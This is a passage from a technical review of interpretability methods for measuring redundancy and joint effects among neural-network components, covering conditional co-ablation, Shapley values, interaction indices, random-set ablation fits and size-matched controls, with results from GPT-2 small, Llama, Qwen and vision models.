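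Edin and colleagues point out that a joint effect is not always the right quantity to estimate. GIM assumes that any disturbance changes all the interacting attention scores, which may be false for a particular component and prompt.

### Conditional co-ablation

To find what can replace particular components, a researcher has to ablate those components and leave the others intact. Head 10.2, the clearest backup in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, has little effect until the name movers are ablated. Yet its interaction with the entire rest of the model is only −0.07, so denoising gives it an effect of only 0.12 logits. Denoising corrupts everything else at once, probably including heads that guide 10.2's attention.

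Gong and colleagues turned this into a search method, conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and a list of candidates. The procedure is:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how far the logits move.
3. Ablate all of S together and record the new logits.
4. With S still ablated, ablate each candidate in turn and measure how far the logits move from those in step 3.
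5. Subtract each candidate's result in step 2 from its result in step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

The score of candidate u is therefore the growth in its effect:

score(u) = E(effect of u after ablating S) − E(effect of u in the intact model)

E measures the size of a change in the logits. If ablating u changes the logit of token i by vᵢ, and the intact model gives that token the probability pᵢ, then:

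E(v) = average over prompts of [ sum over all tokens i of pᵢ · (vᵢ − v̄)² ]

Here v̄ is the average of the changes, weighted by the same probabilities. E is a variance, and it is zero when every logit shifts by the same amount, which would leave the predictions unchanged. The researcher does not have to specify a right answer, but E does not measure direction, so a head that switches from harming the task to helping it by the same amount could get a score near zero.

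The method takes 2n + 2 runs over the prompts for n candidates. GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads when the name movers are the primary set, so the method needs 284 runs. Testing every pair of a candidate and a name mover would take twice as many runs and still miss interactions among larger groups. Scoring took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small on one graphics processor and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

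### Why the intact model is not enough

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their proof constructs a network with a backup b and an irrelevant component n, which both output 1. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when a researcher has ablated it. The logits are:

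logits = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

Here w is the change in the logits that produces the behaviour, and n does not appear in the formula. In the intact model, q is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating either b or n alone therefore has no effect. The gradient for b is (1 − q) · w, which is zero, as is the gradient for n. Since b and n have the same output, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, any score calculated from these three quantities gives them the same rank.

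Ablating the primary set sets q to 0, so the bracket equals b. Ablating b then removes w from the logits, while ablating n still has no effect. Conditional co-ablation therefore gives b a positive score and n a score of zero.

The proof covers only perfectly dormant backups and scores that treat each component separately. Methods that relate components to one another, or use knowledge of the task, can do better without any ablation. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the strength of their output tracks that of the name movers. This ranking found the known backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did.

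### Recovering the known backups

They tested the method on the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues documented in GPT-2 small. They scored each ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Measurements used | Score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
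| Intact model | GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Model without name movers | Effect of ablating each head | 0.758 |
| Model without name movers | Gradient estimate | 0.767 |
| Both | Change in GradDrop score | 0.938 |
| Both | Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's effect after the name movers are removed with its effect in the intact model. Measuring only after the removal also picks up heads that were important all along, and subtracting the intact effect filters them out. The gradient version works almost as well as exact ablation once it makes the same comparison.

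Even with an AUC of 0.941, the ranking has many false positives near the top. Only four of the eight documented backups are among the first eight heads, and about six are among the first twenty. The labels may partly explain this, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the documented backups matter about as much with the name movers as without them.

The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used only attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact model to assemble a second list of five dormant heads. Conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for single effects. Three of the five heads are also on the original list, so the two tests are not fully independent.

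To check that the ranking depends on which heads they removed, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. When they removed these sets instead, the AUC for the documented backups averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The ranking therefore depends on removing the name movers in particular, not just on causing a disturbance of similar size.

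### Does the ranking complete the circuit?

Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding the top eight heads makes an incomplete circuit respond more like the model. They removed the name movers from both and compared the resulting drops in logit difference. The gap between the two drops is the circuit's incompleteness for this one ablation:

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
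| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| Documented circuit | 0.30 |
| With the top eight from conditional co-ablation added | 0.24 |
| With the eight largest effects after removal added | 0.18 |

Conditional co-ablation halves the gap and does slightly better than the documented circuit. The simpler ranking, by effect after removal alone, reduces the gap further but includes only one of the documented backups in its top eight. Evidently, a circuit can match the size of the model's response without containing the heads that produce it.

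They therefore also removed the name movers together with each selected set, and compared the damage with that from removing the name movers and the documented backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart for conditional co-ablation, 1.71 for the simpler ranking and 1.24 for random heads. They describe 0.99 as a close match, but it is more than a third of the intact model's logit difference of 2.57.

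The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Twelve tests, with name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate token heads as the primary set, measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. Each test ablated the primary set, held a remaining head at its output from the intact run, and recorded the further loss. The ranking from conditional co-ablation agreed with this measure in eleven of the twelve tests, but the average rank correlation was only +0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201), which is too weak to predict which individual heads will compensate.

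In each of eight models other than GPT-2, expanding an induction circuit with the heads that conditional co-ablation selected worked better than expanding it with random heads. In a stricter comparison with each model's next most induction-like heads, the selected heads did better in five of the eight models.

### Choosing the first set

Conditional co-ablation requires the analyst to supply the primary set, and the result depends heavily on that choice. When Gong and colleagues added one unrelated head to the three name movers, the AUC fell to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Years of earlier work had identified the right primary set for the name circuit. For a new behaviour, the analyst has to find one with another method, which may itself miss redundant components.

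Greedy pruning methods such as ACDC can sometimes identify the component to ablate first. In a two-input OR gate, ACDC keeps one input, and conditional co-ablation can then find the other by ablating the one ACDC kept. This fails if any one of three components is enough. ACDC again keeps only one, but after an analyst ablates it, either of the other two is still enough, so removing just one of them has no larger effect than before. Both score zero, and the analyst would have to ablate two of the three together before the last one showed any effect.

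## Putting a number on joint importance

Some methods score every component by its effect across many combinations of ablated components. Unlike conditional co-ablation, these methods do not need a primary set.

### The Shapley value

The best-known of these scores comes from game theory. In the 1950s, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. In a network, the members are components and the quantity to divide is their joint effect. Suppose a researcher removes the components one at a time and credits each with the extra damage its removal causes. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of removal:

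φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of components removed before i. With two components there are only two orders, so the Shapley value of A is the average of its single effect and its conditional effect after B is gone. For the earlier two-component networks, each with a logit difference of 2, this gives:

| Network | Damage if A goes first (single effect) | Damage if A goes second | Shapley value of A |
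|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AND | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the OR network, A gets half of the joint effect instead of zero. In the AND network, A and B split the 2 logits instead of each getting credit for all of them. The values always sum to the joint effect. But A scores 1 in all three networks, so you can't tell from the score whether two components have additive effects, replace each other or depend on each other.

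The Shapley value can also be written with the interaction terms I(T) from earlier, by dividing each term equally among the components in its set:

φ(i) = sum over all T containing i of I(T) / |T|

For two components, this is the single effect plus half the interaction. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) also ignores interactions beyond pairs in larger sets when it ranks attention heads for pruning in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. This can give badly wrong values. In the earlier networks of three components, where any one is enough, any two are enough, or all three are needed, the true value of each component is always 0.67, but using only pairs gives 0, 2 and 0, respectively. The study also calculates its terms from the entropy of the heads' attention choices rather than from ablation damage, so its scores do not measure how much the output depends on a head.

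### Equal credit for a primary and its backup

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) lists the properties that make the Shapley value attractive. A component that never changes the result gets a score of zero. Two components get the same score if swapping one for the other never changes the result. If a performance measure is the sum of two others, each component's score is the sum of its scores under those two. Only the Shapley value has all these properties and also divides the full total among the components.

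Because the score gives interchangeable components equal credit, it also cannot identify a dormant backup. In the earlier preemption network, A and B have the same single and conditional effects, so each gets 1.5 of the 3 logits, although only A contributes in the intact network.

The name circuit in GPT-2 small is a real example. Gong and colleagues report joint effects of 0.28 for the name movers, 0.30 for the backups and 1.30 for both. If each group counts as one component, these effects give Shapley values of 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups. The backups have the slightly higher value, even though the name movers directly contribute more than four times as much in the intact model.

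### Sampling orders of removal

Computing an exact Shapley value requires measuring the damage from removing every possible set of components, so researchers average over a random sample of removal orders instead. Ghorbani and Zou did this with mean ablation on Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, each of which responds to a pattern in the image.

They saved time in two ways. Once removing filters had practically stopped the network from working, they counted all later removals in that order as harmless. They also kept a confidence interval for each filter's score and continued sampling only the filters whose membership in the top 100 was still uncertain. On a smaller network, the second method cut the samples for most filters from about 100,000 to fewer than 10,000. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same sampling strategy for networks that learn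 one task after another.

Removing the ten highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for one kind of image, such as zebras. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values did more damage to the chosen category than removing those with the largest effects when removed alone. This is evidence that measuring a filter in many contexts helps find sets whose removal does damage, though it does not show which filters can replace each other.

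Redundant components may still get little credit in a large, fragile network. Suppose a network fails completely once a random tenth of its components are gone. A component that nothing can replace gets credit if it is removed before the failure, which happens in 10% of orders. A member of an OR pair gets credit only if it is removed before the failure and its partner is already gone, which happens in 0.5% of orders. Its score is a twentieth of the irreplaceable component's, rather than half.

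Researchers who apply Shapley values to language models usually choose units that keep the number of combinations manageable. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of an attention head among its queries, keys and values. These three parts have only eight combinations, so the calculation is exact.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) scored the 256 experts of Mixtral-8x7B, which are sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. Each layer has eight experts and uses two for each token. Sampling 1,000 removal orders to compute the scores took just under nine days on one graphics processor. Removing one expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven in that layer had little effect. On school mathematics problems, removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much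 as removing a single high-scoring one.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that the low-scoring experts may be redundant, but a low score can also mean that an expert does little for arithmetic. The researchers acknowledge that individual scores cannot reveal overlapping functions and plan to measure pairs of experts.

The sampled orders already contain some of the missing information. A member of an OR pair and an additive component both average 1 logit of damage, but the damage is spread differently across orders. Removing the OR member causes 2 logits of damage in half of the orders and none in the other half, while removing the additive component causes 1 logit every time.

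In *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, Shamail and McWhite (2025) use this dependence on order. They add input features to a predictive model in random orders, record how much each addition reduces the error, and group the results for each pair by which feature was added first. Their L-score is near +1 if only the feature added first helps, near −1 if only the one added second helps, and near 0 if the order makes no difference.

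Testing every order of n features takes n! sequences, so the researchers sample orders when there are many features. When the target was the product of three features, every pair scored about −0.7. The pair scores showed that the features depend on one another, but seeing that a feature helped only when it was added last required a plot of all three contributions. The researchers tested the method on artificial data, not on the components of a trained network.

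### The limit of a pairwise score

The interaction I(A, B) describes two components in an otherwise intact network. The same pair may interact differently once other components are gone, so the Shapley interaction index averages the pair's interaction over all combinations of the other components. The Shapley–Taylor index instead divides the interaction terms of larger sets among smaller sets. If it is calculated only up to pairs, each pair gets a third of every three-way term that contains it, according to the formulas in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Both indices measure performance rather than damage, so a positive value usually means synergy and a negative one redundancy, the opposite of I(A, B).

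In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) proved that such scores fail on a simple function, the three-way XOR. Its output is 1 if an odd number of three random bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing one or two of the bits does not help predict the output, but all three together determine it.

If any bit is unknown, the average prediction is ½. Revealing the last bit raises it to 1 or lowers it to 0. The three-way term is therefore +½ or −½, and all single and pairwise terms are zero. Each pair of bits gets these scores:

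| Pairwise index | Output is 1 | Output is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor, calculated up to triples | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor, calculated only up to pairs | +1/6 | −1/6 |
| Shapley interaction index | +1/4 | −1/4 |

Two irrelevant bits would also score zero. The other two indices reflect the interaction, but their sign depends on the output. As the sign is usually interpreted, the same bits would be synergistic on half of the inputs and redundant on the other half, although the function always combines them the same way.

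Aghilar and colleagues present this as an exact failure of pairwise scores on one function and don't claim to prove that such scores always fail. A researcher who can also calculate the three-way term would find the missing effect.

### Comparing contexts

Their alternative gives each feature three numbers instead of one. They measure how much adding the feature improves the prediction in each context, meaning each combination of the other features, and define:

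unique contribution = smallest gain in any context

redundant contribution = gain when no other feature is present − smallest gain

synergistic contribution = largest gain in any context − gain when no other feature is present

In the XOR example, a bit's gain is zero unless the other two bits are present. When they are, adding the bit reduces the expected squared error from ½ to 0. The three contributions are 0, 0 and ½, so the whole effect counts as synergy.

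The same method works for components if a researcher ablates the whole group and then restores its members. In the OR network, restoring A alone raises the logit difference from 0 to 2, while restoring it when B is already present adds nothing. The smallest gain is therefore 0, the gain alone is 2 and the largest gain is 2. All of A's contribution is redundant. The other made-up networks work out as follows:

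| Network | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components, additive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two components, either is enough (OR) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Two components, both needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Three components, any two are enough | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Three components, all needed | 0 | 0 | 2 |

These numbers distinguish the three networks that share a Shapley value of 1, but they don't distinguish the last two from each other. When any two of three components are enough, the intact network still works after losing any one of them. Yet none of their contribution counts as redundant, because redundancy here means a loss relative to what a component achieves alone, which in this case is nothing.

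Aghilar and colleagues used mean ablation to test all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the name circuit in GPT-2 small. For each pair of heads, they recorded the strongest synergy and redundancy in any context. Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, which makes sense because both signal that a name is a repeat. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head, which form a chain, had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy.

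The results for single heads are harder to interpret. Name mover 9.6 has a redundant contribution of 1.368 logits, but restoring it alone adds only 0.153. The rest comes from its smallest gain, which is −1.214 because restoring the head makes performance worse in some contexts. Most of its "redundancy" is therefore harm rather than a contribution that other heads can replace. Each smallest and largest gain is also an extreme over 512 contexts, so it may come from a combination of ablations that has little to do with the intact network.

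The division into three parts also depends on convention, as Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, show for a version that measures information in bits. Suppose an output is 1 only if two random bits are both 1. Each bit alone provides 0.311 bits of information about the output, and together they provide 0.811. Both of these divisions fit the measurements:

| Convention | Unique to each bit | Redundant | Synergistic |
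|---|---|---|---|
| Least redundancy | 0.311 | 0 | 0.189 |
| Most redundancy | 0 | 0.311 | 0.500 |

The measurements determine only the difference between synergy and redundancy, which is 0.189. Aghilar and colleagues compare the smallest and largest gains, which corresponds to the first row. Van Santen and colleagues prove that, for two sources of information, the division in that row has the least redundancy and synergy, and the most unique information, of any division without negative parts.

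### Ablating random sets

Instead of testing every combination, a researcher can ablate many random sets and fit a model that predicts the damage. The procedure is:

1. Choose random sets of components, ablate each set and record the damage.
2. Fit an additive model, in which the predicted damage is the sum of one number for each ablated component.
3. Test its predictions on sets that played no part in the fit.
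4. If the errors are larger than noise can explain, add terms for pairs of components and test again.

The numbers in the additive model depend on how many components each set contains. If every component has the same independent chance of being ablated, and there are enough sets, the model gives A in the two-component networks these scores:

| Chance of ablation | Additive | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
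| Close to 0% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Close to 100% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The first row matches the single effects, and the average over all removal chances from 0% to 100% is the Shapley value. A redundant component therefore scores low when the randomly removed sets are small, because its partner is usually still there.

An additive model can also fit fairly well when two components are completely redundant. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in damage that the model explains. If each component in the OR pair has a 50% chance of being ablated, an additive model reaches an R² of 0.67, even though ablating either one alone does no damage.

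Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used an additive model to find the heads behind particular abilities. They assumed that only a few heads matter for each ability and treated interactions as noise. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they compared this with ranking heads by their single effects and with a greedy search. The greedy search tests every head, removes the most important one and repeats this until five are gone. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost when they zeroed the five heads each method had chosen:

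| Ability | Single effects (1,024 evaluations) | Greedy search (5,120) | Random sets (100 or 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 47.9 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Writing code | 17.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 | 34.5 |

The greedy search measures conditional effects after its first round, and found the most damaging set every time. For swearing, the random-set method did almost as well with 200 evaluations, while using single effects did much worse. Heads that can replace each other would produce this pattern, but noise in the single effects could too. The random-set method is less reliable about which heads it picks. On the mathematics problems, 100 evaluations recovered on average only one of the two heads with the largest single effects.

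### When an additive model is enough

To include interactions from the start, Butler and colleagues train decision trees to predict a model's performance from the set of ablated parts, then extract the most important interactions from the trees. The method works best when a large interaction comes with smaller ones among the same parts. They applied it to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, three layers at a time, using history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, explained more of the variation in performance when the ablated heads were in later layers. Accounting for interactions when choosing heads to prune also preserved more accuracy than using an additive model.

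Bair and colleagues found no such advantage when they looked for the five most important heads for mathematics. Removing the heads chosen by their additive method, with 300 evaluations across all 1,024 heads, did about as much damage as removing those chosen by Butler and colleagues' method, with 500 evaluations across 96 heads. However, they gave Butler and colleagues' method only a tenth of its original budget, and finding the heads whose removal does the most damage is a different task from finding heads that can replace each other.

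Erramilli treats the choice as something to test, in the August 2026 study of what it calls mechanistic tomography. One experiment used 240 sets of name movers, backups and negative name movers in GPT-2 small. On sets left out of the fit, the predictions improved as follows:

| Model of the damage | R² on unseen sets |
|---|---|
| Additive | 0.752 |
| With name mover–backup interaction | 0.774 |
| With name mover–negative name mover interaction | 0.887 |
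| With all three interactions between groups | 0.907 |

Including the interaction between name movers and backups barely improves the predictions, even though the interaction is large when both groups are removed. Removing the name movers lowered performance by 0.463 logits and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350, but removing both lowered it by 1.869. Most random ablations leave part of each group in place, so this joint effect has little influence on the average error. A model can therefore predict typical ablations well and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing both groups.

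In Qwen-2.5-7B, the additive model was enough to predict the effect of combined interventions on refusal. Erramilli pushed Qwen's activity along eight directions that separate harmful from harmless requests, one in each of eight layers, and measured how strongly Qwen leaned towards opening its reply with a refusal rather than with compliance. The additive model reached an R² of 0.983 on unseen combinations of pushes and unseen prompts. Adding all 28 pairwise terms raised this only to 0.984 and slightly increased the average error.

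This result is for small sets of pushes. None of the pushes removed a component, so the good fit is little evidence about whether Qwen has backups.

Pair terms can be estimated from few measurements if few of them matter. In an artificial system with 64 components and four nonzero effects, Erramilli recovered the interacting pairs using 64 to 72 random combinations, whereas testing every pair individually would take 2,016 tests. Additive models explained less than half of the variation in that system, no matter how many measurements they used.

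### Costs and uses

The table compares what each score measures and how many evaluations it takes. An evaluation is one pass of the altered model over a set of test prompts. Studies use different numbers of prompts, so the counts are only a rough guide to computing time.

| Score | What it measures | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single effect | Damage when everything else is intact | 1,024 evaluations for 1,024 heads |
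| Shapley value | Average share of the joint effect over all orders | About 256,000 for 256 experts, with 1,000 orders |
| Interaction of every pair | Replacement or dependence in an otherwise intact network | About 10,400 for 144 heads |
| Unique, redundant and synergistic parts | How far a component's contribution varies between contexts | 1,024 for 10 heads |
| Additive fit to random sets | Average effect across sets of the chosen size | 100 or 200 for 1,024 heads |
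| Fit with interactions between groups | Which interactions help to predict new ablations | 240 for 13 heads in three groups |

Conditional co-ablation needs fewer evaluations than most of these methods when a researcher already knows which components to remove and wants to find their backups. It takes 284 evaluations for the heads of GPT-2 small.

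## When extra joint damage is evidence of redundancy

When ablating several components together does more damage than the sum of their single effects, researchers often treat the excess as a sign of redundancy. But the excess may also come from how they scored the model, from comparing the joint effect with the wrong number, or from the disruption of removing so much at once.

### Additive in logits, all-or-nothing in accuracy

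Suppose a model gives the right answer a margin of 0.7 logits. Components A and B each add 0.4 to that margin, and the rest of the model subtracts 0.1.

| Condition | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B intact | 0.7 | Right |
| Only A ablated | 0.3 | Right |
| Only B ablated | 0.3 | Right |
| A and B ablated | −0.1 | Wrong |

Removing either component alone has an effect of 0.4 logits, and removing both has an effect of 0.8, so the interaction is zero. In accuracy, removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both loses the answer. This is the pattern of an OR gate, even though neither component replaces any of the other's contribution.

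Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that whether a component appears necessary can also depend on the intervention. Suppose that A and B each contribute −0.4 on a matching prompt with the opposite answer. Replacing A's output with its output on that prompt lowers the margin by 0.8 and changes the answer, while zeroing A lowers the margin by only 0.4 and leaves the answer unchanged. Khemais constructs such cases for two or more components whose effects simply add, with "no repair mechanism at all".

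The problem remains after averaging over many prompts. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and six components each add 0.5 to every margin. The intact model is right 99.9% of the time. Ablating one component lowers accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points, and ablating all six lowers it by about 50 points. The joint effect is about 17 times the sum of the single effects, even though the components' effects on the margin add exactly.

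*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* gives a real example. The researchers showed models images of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. They kept only the images where the model answered this question with the usual colour but gave the visible colour when asked about the picture. In Qwen-VL 7B, they found 21 heads that support the usual-colour answer. Zeroing all 21 changed the answer on 68.4% of the images, while zeroing only the most influential head changed it on 9.4%.

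The paper measures redundancy as the share of changed answers that no single head could change, which was 85.5%. But if each of the 21 heads lowered the remembered answer's margin by only 0.2 logits, the low end of the reported range, their effects would add up to 4.2 logits, which might be enough to change many answers. The paper reports the group's effect only as changed answers, so the interaction in logits is unknown. The 85.5% is good evidence that several heads contribute to the remembered answer, but it doesn't show that they can replace one another.

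Accuracy can also hide damage. No ablation can lower a score of zero, and a model that scores near 100% may lose much of its confidence without changing any answer. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on simple additions and 99.5% on copying a repeated word sequence, but the log-probability of the right answer still varied in both tasks.

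The same problem affects group ablations. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing the six attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B left an average benchmark accuracy of 0.210, compared with 0.206 after removing six random layers. Perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well, was 625 without the attention layers and averaged 41,154 without the random layers. Accuracy alone would suggest that the two ablations did about equal damage.

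Log-probability also has a weakness, because it is not linear in the logits. Suppose a model favors one of two answers by 4 logits, and two components each contribute 2 of them. Removing one component lowers the favored answer's log-probability by 0.11 nats (natural-log units), while removing both lowers it by 0.68, about three times the sum of the individual drops. To test whether effects add, researchers should therefore measure the logit difference.

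If ablating either of two components alone leaves the logit difference unchanged but ablating both lowers it, then any measure that always rises with the logit difference will also show no effect from either single ablation and some effect from the joint one. But when the single ablations have moderate effects, an interaction that appears on one measure may disappear on another.

### The right number to compare with

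*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports that ablating a group of components together did 14 times the damage that individual ablations predict. Ye trained small transformers to sort lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists than they had seen in training. Each model had 16 attention heads and four MLP layers. Ye calls one of these components a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks much higher by a gradient-based score than by the effect of ablating it alone. Across ten training runs, ablating one Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and ablating them together lowered it by 43.8.

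The ratio of 14 comes from dividing 43.8 by 3.1. But if effects added, k components would do k times the damage of an average one, so the right comparison is with 3.1k:

| Components removed jointly | Sum of single effects | Joint effect divided by sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| 3.5 | 10.9 | 4.0 |

Ye does not state how many components the joint ablations removed. In the method section, Ye describes ablating the top two of each class, but the paper's counts average 3.5 Bloat heads per run. The larger number seems more likely, because Ye reports a smaller drop of 25.4 points for what appears to be the top-two ablation.

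The individual runs vary widely. In one, the single effects averaged 9.0 points and the joint effect was 14.0, which is less than the sum even for two components. In two others, the average single effect was slightly negative, so a ratio is meaningless. Subtracting the sum from the joint effect avoids this problem and gives a positive result in nine of the ten runs for either set size.

So the damage to accuracy is superadditive, probably by a factor of about four. Redundancy is only one possible reason. In two runs the joint ablation reduced accuracy to zero, which could be a general breakdown. Ye also does not compare the Bloats with random sets of the same size.

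The way Ye selected the components also inflates the excess. A component counts as a Bloat partly because its measured single effect ranks low, and some measurements are low by chance. The sum of the measured effects therefore understates the sum of the true ones. A researcher can avoid this by selecting components on one set of examples and measuring them on another, as Huang did.

### Disturbances of the same size

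Removing many components at once can put a network into a state that no real input produces. The damage may then exceed the sum of the damage from removing each component alone, even if the components have nothing in common. A researcher can test for this by disturbing the network equally strongly without removing the information those components carry.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* applies this test to an image classifier whose later stages contain six attention blocks and six Mamba blocks, which process the parts of an image as a sequence. Mean-ablating a block changes the running sum by a vector. The researchers used the same vector with its entries shuffled as a control, since shuffling keeps the size of the change the same.

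In the smallest of the three models tested, ablating any one block lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled disturbances lowered it by nearly the same amount. The single-block effects in this model therefore mostly measure how sensitive the network is to disturbance at each position.

For groups, the researchers used two versions of the control. In the first, they shuffled each block's vector separately. This also destroys any alignment between the blocks, which matters because disturbances that point the same way add up to a larger one. In the second, they preserved the alignment by applying the same shuffle to every block in a stage.

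| Blocks | Disturbance | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six attention blocks | Real ablation | 3.0 | 20.6 | 7.0 |
| Six attention blocks | Separate shuffles | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Six attention blocks | Shared shuffle | 3.1 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| Six Mamba blocks | Real ablation | 1.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Six Mamba blocks | Separate shuffles | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Six Mamba blocks | Shared shuffle | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

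Meaningless disturbances of the attention blocks can thus do 2.5 times the damage that their single effects predict. A ratio of 2.5 would not have been evidence of redundancy in this model, but 7.0 is far higher. The control also makes it unlikely that the accuracy scale alone explains the gap between 7.8 and 20.6, because the real and shuffled disturbances have nearly equal single effects on that scale.

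The evidence for pairs is much weaker. For the four pairs of attention blocks with the strongest interactions, removing both blocks did 0.49 to 2.16 points more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The aligned disturbances used as controls did 0.40 to 1.32 points more damage together than the sum of their separate effects, and only one pair clearly exceeded its control.

The large excess for groups shows that the damage depends on what the blocks computed, but it doesn't show which blocks can compensate for the loss of which others. To find out, researchers would have to measure how the remaining blocks respond after an ablation, as Gong and colleagues did when they held the backup name movers at their intact outputs.

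### Random sets

A simpler control is to remove random components, but a single random set is a poor guide. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested sets of 100 heads selected for attending to relevant parts of an image. In one test, they forced the heads to attend to a chosen region and measured how far the model's answer followed. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and +0.17, while individual random sets with the same number of heads in each layer scored between −0.34 and +0.84. Two earlier papers had each compared their heads with only one random set, so the comparison depended heavily on which set they drew.

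In the other test, Kadir and Sonntag blocked the heads from attending to the image. Two of the selected sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, while 250 random sets averaged close to zero. Sets chosen to cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads, scored no more than 0.025. This is strong evidence that the model needs the selected heads in particular.

The number of random sets limits how strong such evidence can be. If b of R random sets score at least as high as the selected set, then:

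p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random sets and 0.004 with 250. A few extreme draws can also dominate an average. The five random removals that averaged a perplexity of 41,154 had a standard deviation of 81,609.

To test for superadditivity, a researcher has to remove the components of each random set together. Huang compared five selected heads with 1,000 random sets, but calculated each random set's score by averaging existing single-head effects. This is a fair control for a claim about average single effects, but it cannot show whether removing random heads together also does extra damage.

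For evidence of redundancy, the researcher should subtract the sum of the single effects from the joint effect, both for the selected set and for each random set, and compare the results. Once all single effects are known, each random set takes one more evaluation. For GPT-2 small, the comparison takes 395 evaluations, made up of 144 single ablations, 250 random sets and the selected set.

Researchers also have to decide which properties the random sets should share with the selected set. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed up to 512 heads and matched the random and selected sets by the number of heads in each layer. Some late layers had too few unselected heads for a separate control, so the random and selected sets overlapped, as they did for the induction community in Pythia-2.8B.

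Removing equal numbers of learned features does not guarantee equal disturbance, because some features are much more active than others. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore adds random features to the control until their combined contribution has about the same length as that of the features being tested. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each selected feature with five others of similar strength. Removing the selected features did more damage than removing the controls even among the least active quarter, so their strength does not explain the difference.

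The result can depend on how the comparison heads are matched. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), ablating one head of Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times the damage of ablating heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times the damage of ablating heads with similarly large output weights.

Removing a set can also do more damage than removing any of the random control sets because its members matter for many tasks. Huang's five heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats on copying, compared with 0.029 for random sets, but four of them are in the first two layers and removing them also harmed arithmetic. About 8% of random sets were as selective for copying over arithmetic, and in a larger repeat of the experiment about 27% were. There is therefore little evidence that the five heads matter especially for copying.

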